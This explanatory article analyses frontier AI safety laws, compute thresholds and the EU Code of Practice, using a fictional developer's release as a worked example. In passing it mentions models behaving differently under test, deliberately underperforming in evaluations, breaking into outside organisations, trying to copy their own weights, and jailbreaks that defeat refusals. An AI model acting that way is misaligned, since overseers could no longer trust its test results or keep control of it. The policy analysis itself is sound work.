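# Safety requirements for frontier AI models and how they are revised

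## What are frontier models, and why regulate them with rules that can change?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. A handful of companies train them on very large collections of text, code and images, and people use them for almost anything, including writing letters and software, answering medical questions and doing scientific research. Since 2023 governments and companies have been working out minimum safety requirements for these models, which set out what a developer must test for, guard against and report. As of early December 2026, the European Union and a few US states have such requirements in law, while the US federal government relies on voluntary agreements and Congress is considering stricter bills. Because models change within months and statutes usually take years to pass, how a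 requirement is revised matters about as much as its original wording.

### The basic terms

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper by two dozen researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. A foundation model learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Anthropic's Mythos fits the definition of a frontier model, but a spam filter doesn't, however good it is. The definition includes models that only might be dangerous because many of the precautions the paper proposes are taken before anyone knows whether a given model is.

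They admit that their definition is too loose for a statute, and legislators have mostly used computing power as a stand-in. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 10^26 training operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws. Each operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. The threshold is a total for all of training, not a speed. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need a little over three years to reach it.

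A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangers it tests for, what it does when it finds them, and who makes those decisions. A developer might commit to testing each new model for the ability to help make a biological weapon, and to holding back any model that scores above a stated level. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as extra training that makes it more likely to refuse dangerous requests.

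SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or extortion without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. For example, a foreseeable chance that a model will guide someone through making a nerve agent that kills 60 people would count, but a model repeating publicly available information would not. The definition changed while the bill was under discussion. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gives the threshold as more than 100 deaths.

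### Why ordinary product rules fit badly

Frontier models strain three assumptions that usually go unstated in rules for products like kettles and car seats: the maker knows what the product can do, the product has a main purpose, and a test passed before sale is still informative a year later.

Developers find out what a model can do largely after they have trained it. Anderljung and colleagues write that a model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add data and computing power, while particular abilities, such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, can appear quite suddenly. Researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are, but the case for caution doesn't depend on them, because users keep finding new abilities in models already on the market. For example, asking a model to reason step by step turned out to improve its answers. Fine-tuning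 on specialist data, or access to a calculator and a search engine, can raise performance again with the underlying model largely unchanged. Users also find failures late, as when one discovered, years after OpenAI deployed GPT-3, that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

Regulation is also difficult because one model has many uses, and the harm often depends on a context that the developer never sees. A model that can write a company's internal newsletter can also write propaganda. Much AI regulation deals with this by setting special rules for particular settings, such as policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues accept that such rules are useful but argue that they miss some of the worst cases, because criminals and hostile governments are not regulated businesses in safety-critical sectors. On this view, the model's developer must have some duties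 too.

Safety tests also have limits. A result applies to a model with the tools and prompting techniques available at the time, and it covers only dangers that somebody thought to test for. Attackers keep inventing "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's training to refuse. Models can also behave differently under test than in use, which worries researchers more as the stakes rise. Safety frameworks can fall behind new models, as Mythos showed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine regulatory schemes, recounts that the model's reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own pushed the White House to consider government review before release. CSIS describes this as a threshold that existing voluntary frameworks "were not designed to anticipate". The 2023 white paper would build revision into the rules by requiring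 the risk assessment to be repeated, and the safeguards updated, whenever significant new information about a released model comes to light.

### The evidence dilemma

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an evidence dilemma for regulators: AI moves so fast that acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for more evidence may leave society open to serious harm.

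New York's RAISE Act gives a small example of the first danger. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and strong model associated with distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A version of the New York bill then specifically covered distilled models, which CSIS reads as probably a response to R1. Other techniques could also produce small, powerful models, which the clause would not have covered. Legislators dropped it before the bill became law. Anderljung and colleagues also worry that heavy rules adopted in haste could burden research on making AI reliable and entrench the companies already in the lead.

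Delaying regulation carries a different risk, because the release of a model can be impossible to reverse. In February 2023, Meta gave researchers access on request to the weights of its LLaMA model, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites. Nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, whereas a legislature can repeal a bad rule, even if slowly. This difference seems to me the best argument for acting before the evidence is complete, although it doesn't help in choosing what to require.

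California uses the law to produce the missing evidence. Under SB 53, as Ziosi describes it, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the basis for it, and gives public bodies the means to check. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* likewise presents the law as a way to build an evidence base for later regulation without halting the technology's development. The approach is sensible, but most of the evidence comes from the companies being regulated. The Carnegie report itself recommends that California strengthen its capacity for outside evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Risks can also change while the state gathers evidence. The report records that risks which were hypothetical when SB 53 passed had been documented within a year, including models that broke into outside databases.

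Rules that can change ease the dilemma but don't remove it. If a requirement is easy to revise, an early mistake does less harm, and legislators need less certainty before they start. Anderljung and colleagues, who worry about "ossification", similarly want technically informed processes to update the requirements regularly. But the same flexibility makes requirements easy to loosen. Companies know far more about their models than regulators do, and according to the white paper, this gap invites capture, where a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. It therefore matters who revises the rules and on what evidence.

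### Three building blocks, and how much of each exists

The white paper proposes three things. First, safety researchers, academics, companies and consumer representatives would set standards and keep refining them, and governments might later make these binding. Second, regulators would get information about what developers are building and what has gone wrong. Third, there would be a way to secure compliance, which could range from voluntary certification, through fines, to licensing.

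Lawmakers have gone furthest on visibility. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws, and the EU also requires incident reports.

A weaker form of standard-setting exists in law. The EU's AI Act states four broad duties for developers of the most powerful models, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail. California requires each large developer to explain how it takes account of national and international standards, but leaves the content to the developer.

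Compliance is the most uneven area. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The penalty enforces duties to publish a framework, follow it and report truthfully, but the law does not limit how dangerous a model may be. Illinois also requires outside evaluation. None of these laws requires a licence, and Anderljung and colleagues did not want one for the models of 2023. They reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate. They thought it might then have to cover development as well as release, because thieves can steal a model, and companies use it internally, before it is released. They compared this to experimental aircraft, which need special certification in the United States before testing.

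### From voluntary policies to bills with teeth, 2023–2026

The first safety frameworks were voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in late 2023, and OpenAI also publicly called for licences for powerful models that year. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, also issued in 2023, set the computing threshold that most state bills later borrowed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to write such frameworks. By CSIS's count, twenty companies had signed.

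California's legislature tried to go well beyond promises with SB 1047, a bill from Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million, along with some fine-tuned versions. Developers would have had to be able to switch off models under their control and to submit safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The bill would also have put duties on auditors and the operators of computing clusters, and created a state Board of Frontier Models. CSIS reports that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time.

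Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, and said that any framework had to keep pace with the technology. But he wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that safety protocols "must be adopted".

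Newsom's point about size is fair, because computing power is only a proxy for danger. His point about settings is weaker, because the worst misuse need not happen in a setting that a regulator supervises. For narrow models built to do something dangerous, such as designing toxic molecules, Anderljung and colleagues recommend separate, targeted law, partly because the developer's intent is easier to establish. Newsom also undercut his own objection exactly a year after the veto by signing SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 threshold and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 dropped the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement and its duties on computing providers.

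That signature came in 2025, the year of the first binding rules. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025.

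The US federal government acted later, and its first step was voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). A draft in May had allowed 90 days. Both versions ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. By 13 October, however, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the result as a "de facto" licensing system whose framework the administration had not published.

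In mid-September, Senate negotiators had a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The same week, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. In early December, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). In September, the Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* had warned that treating such commitments as permanent could mean a decade of promises without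 enforceable accountability.

Three bills before Congress, FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI, would replace voluntary promises with legal requirements. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which describes them as of 4 December, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a testing regime for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None is law, and SAFE AI is still a discussion draft. If Congress passed SAFE AI, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

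## Which models and developers should be covered?

The European Union and the three US states with frontier AI laws (California, New York and Illinois) all start with training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, while all three states set theirs at 10^26. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Counting the operations

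The EU's executive, the European Commission (2025), explains how to do the count in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For many language models a simple approximation is enough:

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from, often about the length of a short word. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the model forward takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

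A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is more than three times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the US state threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is about this size, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. EU law presumes that such a model belongs in its most demanding class, general-purpose models "with systemic risk", but California law doesn't count it as a frontier model.

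Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reach. With 16,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of peak, the same training run would take about 65 days. The Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30%. An error of that size would still leave a model at 3.6 × 10^25 operations above the 10^25 threshold, but a developer could in good faith report 9 × 10^24 for a model that had exceeded it.

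Deciding which computing to count is harder than calculating the amount. The Commission's general rule is to count all computing that contributed to the model's abilities. If a developer has another model write 100 practice examples and keeps the best ten, the computing used to write all 100 counts, unless the examples are public. Computing used for safety tests, failed experiments, and training the larger "parent" model in distillation does not count.

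### Why regulators use compute

A company can estimate a big training run's total compute before there is a model to test, because it has to reserve chips and plan its data in advance. EU developers should make that estimate before the run starts, and they have two weeks to notify the Commission once they know a model will exceed the threshold. Compute is also easy to calculate, and it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in a single number.

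A high threshold also exempts most of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for national and international AI institutions, points out that only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

Compute thresholds are useful only if training compute is related to ability, and among models of the same generation the relationship is fairly strong. Epoch AI tested this by estimating the training compute of several models from their scores on standard tests, then comparing the estimates with the known figures. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to separate a model trained with 10^24 FLOP from one trained with 10^26, but not to reliably separate two models just above and below a threshold. The tests also measured general skill at language, mathematics and science,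 which isn't the same as danger.

### Why a fixed line drifts

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year, so a fixed compute threshold that once captured the most capable models gradually starts to miss some that are just as capable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to regulate AI through its chips, quotes the researcher Sara Hooker's conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

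Distillation widens the gap. Suppose a company uses the 400-billion-parameter model above to write 5 trillion tokens of private training text, then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on them. Writing the text takes about 4 × 10^24 operations and the training about 9 × 10^23. The total is near 5 × 10^24, half the EU threshold, although much of the small model's ability comes from the larger model, which took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train.

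Training after the initial run poses a different problem, because a small amount can change a model significantly. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in the initial run. The EU, like California, adds a developer's own later training to the total, which closes the most obvious gap but barely changes the total. Changes by other companies are mostly not covered. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines give a company that modifies someone else's model a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that means more than 1.2 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning, which is above the EU threshold. The rule exempts thousands of firms that adapt models for customer service or legal work, but it would also exempt someone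 who used little compute to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

The last source of drift is inference, the computing used when people run the model. A model that works through a problem at length, or tries many answers and picks the best, can outperform a larger one that replies at once. *Beyond Training* (September 2026), a paper on regulating inference, compares existing training-compute thresholds and finds that none imposes any duty on inference. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably all below 10^25, although they belonged to a family built to use more computing on each answer.

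*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests measuring models by a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. With equal weights, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would get the same score if it used ten times as much on each answer. The paper calls the measure imperfect. It is also less practical for regulators because training compute is fixed by the time a model is released, but customers decide how much compute the model uses on each answer and can change that at any time.

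How much this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. *The Closing Window* (2026), an August paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says training thresholds work only if two conditions hold. Advanced models must need large, monitored computing clusters, and models below the threshold must stay harmless. Training spread over many small sites would undermine the first condition. That matters a great deal for a government trying to stop a secret training run, but less for laws such as SB 53, under which companies report on themselves. The second condition applies to every law with a threshold, and distillation, inference and more efficient algorithms all make it harder to meet.

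### How many models are above each line?

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25 operations, and another 22 that it thinks are probably below but can't rule out. Only two have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so these counts are minimums. Many of the figures are guesses based on test scores, because developers often don't publish how much compute they used.

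For now, forecasts are the better guide. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) centrally projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a slow scenario and 80 in a fast one. By 2030, its central projection is 235, with a range from 61 to 528. These figures exclude variants fine-tuned from the same training run. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028.

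A fixed compute threshold meant to cover only a few exceptional models will soon cover many. In Epoch AI's central scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold would have to rise tenfold about every eighteen months to remain the same fraction of the largest run's compute.

The threshold has to rise if the aim is to regulate only the leaders, and fall if the aim is to cover any model above a certain level of danger, because that level takes less computing to reach each year. People who call a threshold "outdated" can mean that it is too low or too high. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its threshold, which tens of models were expected to pass within months, and that the Commission had not committed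 to doing so. The threshold was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, California may instead lower its threshold to 10^25 under AB 1, a bill introduced on 7 December 2026. The bill is only a proposal, and the new session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. Lowering the threshold seems to me more logical for catastrophic risk, since a model doesn't become safer when a competitor trains a bigger one. But a lower threshold covers more companies, so a second test of who should carry the heavier duties becomes more important.

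### Other ways to decide who is covered

Two imaginary models help to compare the options. In the first case, a small company with almost no revenue trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens. Training takes 5.4 × 10^23 operations, about a twentieth of the EU threshold, but the model is very good at helping amateurs grow a dangerous virus. In the second case, a large company trains a general chatbot inefficiently, using 2 × 10^26 operations, and the chatbot can do nothing dangerous that older free models can't.

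Testing for dangerous abilities is the most direct approach. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), issued by the US in June 2026, tells agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities rather than setting a compute figure. The director of the National Security Agency decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train models to the test. It also prevents companies from working out for themselves whether they are covered, though the order lets developers ask and lets agencies share results. The benchmark covers only hacking, and submitting a model is voluntary. This kind of test also can't be run until a model exists, so it can't replace compute as an early warning.

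Revenue tests are meant to keep heavy duties away from companies that can't afford them. According to the California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, the bill added a revenue test, then set at $100 million a year, to protect smaller startups. The final figure is $500 million, and Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that it includes the revenue of affiliated companies. Developers below it still have to publish a basic report with each new frontier model and report serious incidents, but they don't need a safety framework. Revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell could train the most capable model in the world and still avoid the heavier duties.

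A spending test would cover that laboratory. SB 27, another California bill of 7 December 2026, targets developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past twelve months, counting computing and pay, and have trained at least one model using more than 10^25 operations.

Revenue and spending are facts about a company, and lawmakers could go further by regulating the company instead of the model. Its duties would then cover everything it builds and uses, including systems it never releases. The argument for this is strongest where the danger comes from a company's work as a whole, such as using many models together to speed up its own research. SB 53 partly does this. Training one frontier model makes a company a frontier developer, and a large developer's framework must deal with risks from internal use. But the duties still concern frontier models.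 If a smaller model causes a serious incident, Gluck notes, the law encourages but doesn't require the developer to report it.

The EU adds a regulator's judgement to its threshold. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, but has to prove it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, a law firm's copy of the relevant annex, lists the criteria. They include test results, autonomy, the tools a model can use, unusual kinds of data such as biological sequences, and reach, which the Commission presumes is high once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months,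 according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, and the Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk.

| Basis for coverage | Small model that helps amateurs grow a virus | Large, harmless chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | Missed | Covered |
| Classified cyber benchmark | Missed, because the benchmark doesn't test biology | Not covered |
| Compute and revenue (SB 53) | Missed | Covered, with the full duties |
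| Compute and spending (SB 27, proposed) | Missed | Covered if the company spends enough |
| Company-wide duties | Missed, because the company is small | Covered, along with the company's other models |
| Compute and designation (EU) | Covered only if the Commission finds out and designates it | Covered unless the developer proves it harmless |

Missing the virus model is a worse mistake than wrongly covering the chatbot, because it could lead to deaths. Wrongly covering the chatbot means paperwork for a rich company, and the EU has a way to correct it. Every option that relies on size misses the virus model. Only a test of ability or a regulator's decision can bring it under the rules, and both require someone to look closely at an obscure model from an obscure company.

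I would therefore keep compute as a first filter and let a regulator add models below the threshold or exempt models above it, much as the EU does. One weakness of the EU's version is that the Commission has to find that a model's abilities or impact are equivalent to those of "the most advanced models". A model that is excellent at virology but mediocre at everything else may not qualify, and a model that qualifies this year may no longer qualify in two years, though it will be just as dangerous. A fixed description of the dangerous ability would work better than a comparison with the leading models.

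The Commission also can't designate a model that isn't general-purpose. Under its rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines exclude models that can only play chess, transcribe speech or predict the weather, even if they were trained with 10^24 operations. Excluding weather models is sensible, but the same rule would exclude a model that only designs toxins.

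### Research with models just under the line

The weakness of size limits is most serious when a company has a reason to stay under them. SB 27 would limit how much of their computing power the biggest developers could devote to AI research, and make them wait before using a new model in that research. Both rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations, so a company could use that model to develop the next generation of AI the day it was finished.

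Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make this their main objection to the bill's design in *Analyzing SB 27*. They work on AI forecasting at the AI Futures Project, want the bill to pass and have advised one of its co-sponsors. They think algorithms are probably improving so fast that a new model under the threshold could already outperform the older, larger models that a wait of several months would leave available.

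That is a strong claim, because if the older model used 10^26 operations, the new one has to make up a factor of ten within the waiting period, whose length the bill leaves blank. Algorithms would have to improve extremely fast to do that alone in a few months, although distillation and more inference would help. But the objection doesn't depend on the claim being true today. Each improvement in efficiency makes a model just under a fixed threshold more useful for research, and a company that faces a limit on its large models has a strong incentive to invest in small ones.

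Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP of compute. Removing it would do little harm to small companies, because the $1 billion test already excludes them. But the rules would then cover trivial programs, such as a small model that sorts training data, and a company might have to wait months to use one. Setting a much lower threshold would avoid most of these cases, as would exempting models that can't do useful research on their own.

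The spending test needs the same fix. It counts only research on models above 10^25, so a company could shift work to smaller models until it fell below $1 billion and escaped the limit on research computing. Even with that change, startups outside the law could use the big developers' newest models for AI research without waiting, and Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would get back to those developers.

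## What do the laws now in force require?

Of the four main frontier AI laws, only the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 were in force in early December 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on 1 January 2027, although the Illinois act's main duties don't apply until 2028. All four laws require large developers to document their risk management and report serious incidents, but the EU gives the most detail on how a company should test a model and decide whether to release it.

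*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff that links to the amending bill, gives January 1, 2027 as RAISE's start date. Other accounts give different dates, partly because New York rewrote the law after the governor signed it. The amended text of March 2026 is the version that applies.

Suppose a San Francisco company called Larkfield has annual revenue of $2 billion. In February 2027 it begins training a model that will take 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and it plans to release the model in Europe and the United States on 1 September. Larkfield exceeds every size threshold in the four laws, so it has the full set of duties.

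### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act gives developers of the most powerful models four duties. They must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from intruders. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains how to meet these duties in a 40-page chapter on safety and security with ten commitments.

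According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and a board of member states accept the voluntary Code as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act, and signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty. But the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The Commission lists 21 full signatories to the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Meta still has all four duties under Article 55, but must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means. Kodama and Chen quote guidelines in which the Commission suggests a "gap analysis" comparing the company's own measures with those in the Code. The Commission also warns non-signatories in the guidelines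 to expect more requests for information and for access to their models, since the regulator will know less about how they work.

Larkfield signs the Code of Practice. Its new model must comply from the day of release, but models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### During training

Larkfield notifies the Commission on 1 February that its model will exceed the EU threshold. Under the Code, it then has four weeks to approve a safety framework and another five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

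In the framework, Larkfield describes several levels of dangerous ability, the safeguards it would need at each, and roughly when it expects a model to reach the next level. It also names who is responsible for managing the risks and says whether outsiders, such as governments, influence the decision to proceed. During training, Larkfield runs quick, automated tests at preset points, such as each time the total computing used doubles. A worrying result should lead to a deeper assessment.

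California's law also applies from the start of training. As a large developer, Larkfield has to publish a framework on its website that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, who makes decisions, how it secures the weights and how it uses outside evaluators. It can remove trade secrets and details that would help attackers. SB 53 doesn't require any particular safeguard before training starts. As the Future of Privacy Forum notes, the vetoed SB 1047 would have required safety protocols and cybersecurity protections before then.

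New York requires a similar framework, which Kodama and Chen describe as more detailed than California's. Larkfield must also file a statement with the Department of Financial Services naming its owners, addresses and contacts before operating a frontier model in the state, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Large developers share the cost of running the scheme, and the department can charge up to $1,000 a day for failing to comply. Illinois will not require a framework until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so Larkfield can train and release this model before then.

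### Using the model inside the company

By June, training is over and Larkfield's engineers are using the model to write code and run experiments. No customer has used it, but someone could steal it, and it could do damage if it got out of a test environment.

SB 53 requires Larkfield to cover internal use in its framework. Larkfield must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The framework New York requires must cover internal use too.

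It is less certain whether European law covers models before release. The Code's signatories promise to manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release, and to continue developing or using a model only if the risks are acceptable. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. A company could argue that the Act doesn't yet apply to a model still under test, whatever the Code says. The Code's drafters take the opposite view, citing two of the Act's recitals for the principle that risk management starts during development. This disagreement began to matter in practice in the summer of 2026, when models under test broke into outside organisations.

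### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Before release, Larkfield has to identify the risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats these steps.

Larkfield must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful people. It also has to look for other risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes scenarios describing how the harm might happen.

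The analysis combines tests of the model with other evidence, including past incidents, expert interviews and forecasts. Larkfield then estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The Code allows these estimates to take any form from a rating such as "moderate" to a range of probabilities and costs in euros.

The standards for the tests are stricter. Testers have to bring out the model's full ability, using at least as much skill and equipment as the people who might misuse it, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. Where appropriate, they should get a version with as few safeguards as possible, because they can learn little about what a model knows about viruses if it refuses to discuss them. They also need enough time, and Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks. For a release on 1 September, testing should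 therefore begin by about 4 August.

Some of the testers must be independent of Larkfield, unless its model is no more dangerous than one already assessed or the company searches early and can't find anyone qualified. If it can't find anyone qualified, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Suppose Larkfield worries that its model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. It asks 60 novices to carry out a harmless stand-in for the procedure with only a search engine, and another 60 to do it with the model. Twelve succeed with the search engine and 20 with the model, so the model raises the success rate by a factor of about 1.7. Larkfield's framework requires stronger safeguards at a factor of 2.

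The model's measured factor is below the line, but with only 60 people in each group, the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9 to 3.1. The Code requires a safety margin to allow for this sort of uncertainty, for later improvements in the model, and for safeguards that fail. Larkfield has decided that any result above 1.5 counts as reaching the line, so it has to add the safeguards.

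Larkfield chose both the 2 and the 1.5 itself. The Code requires the company's levels to be measurable and to include at least one that the model hasn't reached, but it doesn't say where to put them or how wide the margin should be. A rival that drew its line at 3 and started its margin at 2.5 could release the same model with no extra safeguards. The AI Office could challenge the rival's reasoning, but it would have no official figure to compare with the rival's.

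### Safeguards and the security of the weights

The Code doesn't prescribe particular safeguards either. Its examples include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and giving access to vetted users first. Larkfield's safeguards must withstand attempts to defeat them, for example with jailbreaks or by fine-tuning the refusals away. Larkfield must test this to the extent that its decision to release the model depends on the safeguards working. If the risk is still too high with the safeguards in place, Larkfield must hold back or restrict the model, and it may have to withdraw or recall a model already in use.

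The security requirements are much more specific. At a minimum, Larkfield has to protect the weights against insiders and against a well-equipped criminal group, which Samwald and colleagues define as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The group already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. A hostile intelligence service could spend far more. Larkfield has to plan for an attack by one only if it expects it, although a company with $2 billion in revenue probably should expect it. The insiders include the model itself, which might try to copy its own weights to another computer.

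The required measures include a register of every device that holds the weights, strong encryption, background checks on staff with access, and isolated environments for running the model. Larkfield can replace a listed measure with another that serves the same purpose. These duties last until the company deletes the weights or publishes them for download. They don't apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can already download.

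The three states leave these choices to the company. SB 53 requires Larkfield to describe how it protects its weights and to do what it describes.

### What Larkfield files and publishes at release

By 1 September, Larkfield has to give the AI Office a Model Report explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. The report includes all relevant test results and at least five random examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can judge for themselves what a score means. It also covers the safeguards and their limitations, any available reports from outside evaluators, and how Larkfield expects to develop the model over the next six months.

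Larkfield doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release the model. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, Larkfield can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, by 22 September, as long as it sends a shorter version with the main justification without delay. The office might therefore see the complete test results three weeks after the public starts using the model. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

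The main duty in California and New York is publication. Before release, Larkfield must publish a transparency report that states the model's intended uses and restrictions, summarizes its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and describes any role outside evaluators played. Neither state requires it to hire outside evaluators. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Illinois also requires public reports on new frontier models, though many of that law's duties begin in 2028.

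### Who is responsible, and who can speak up

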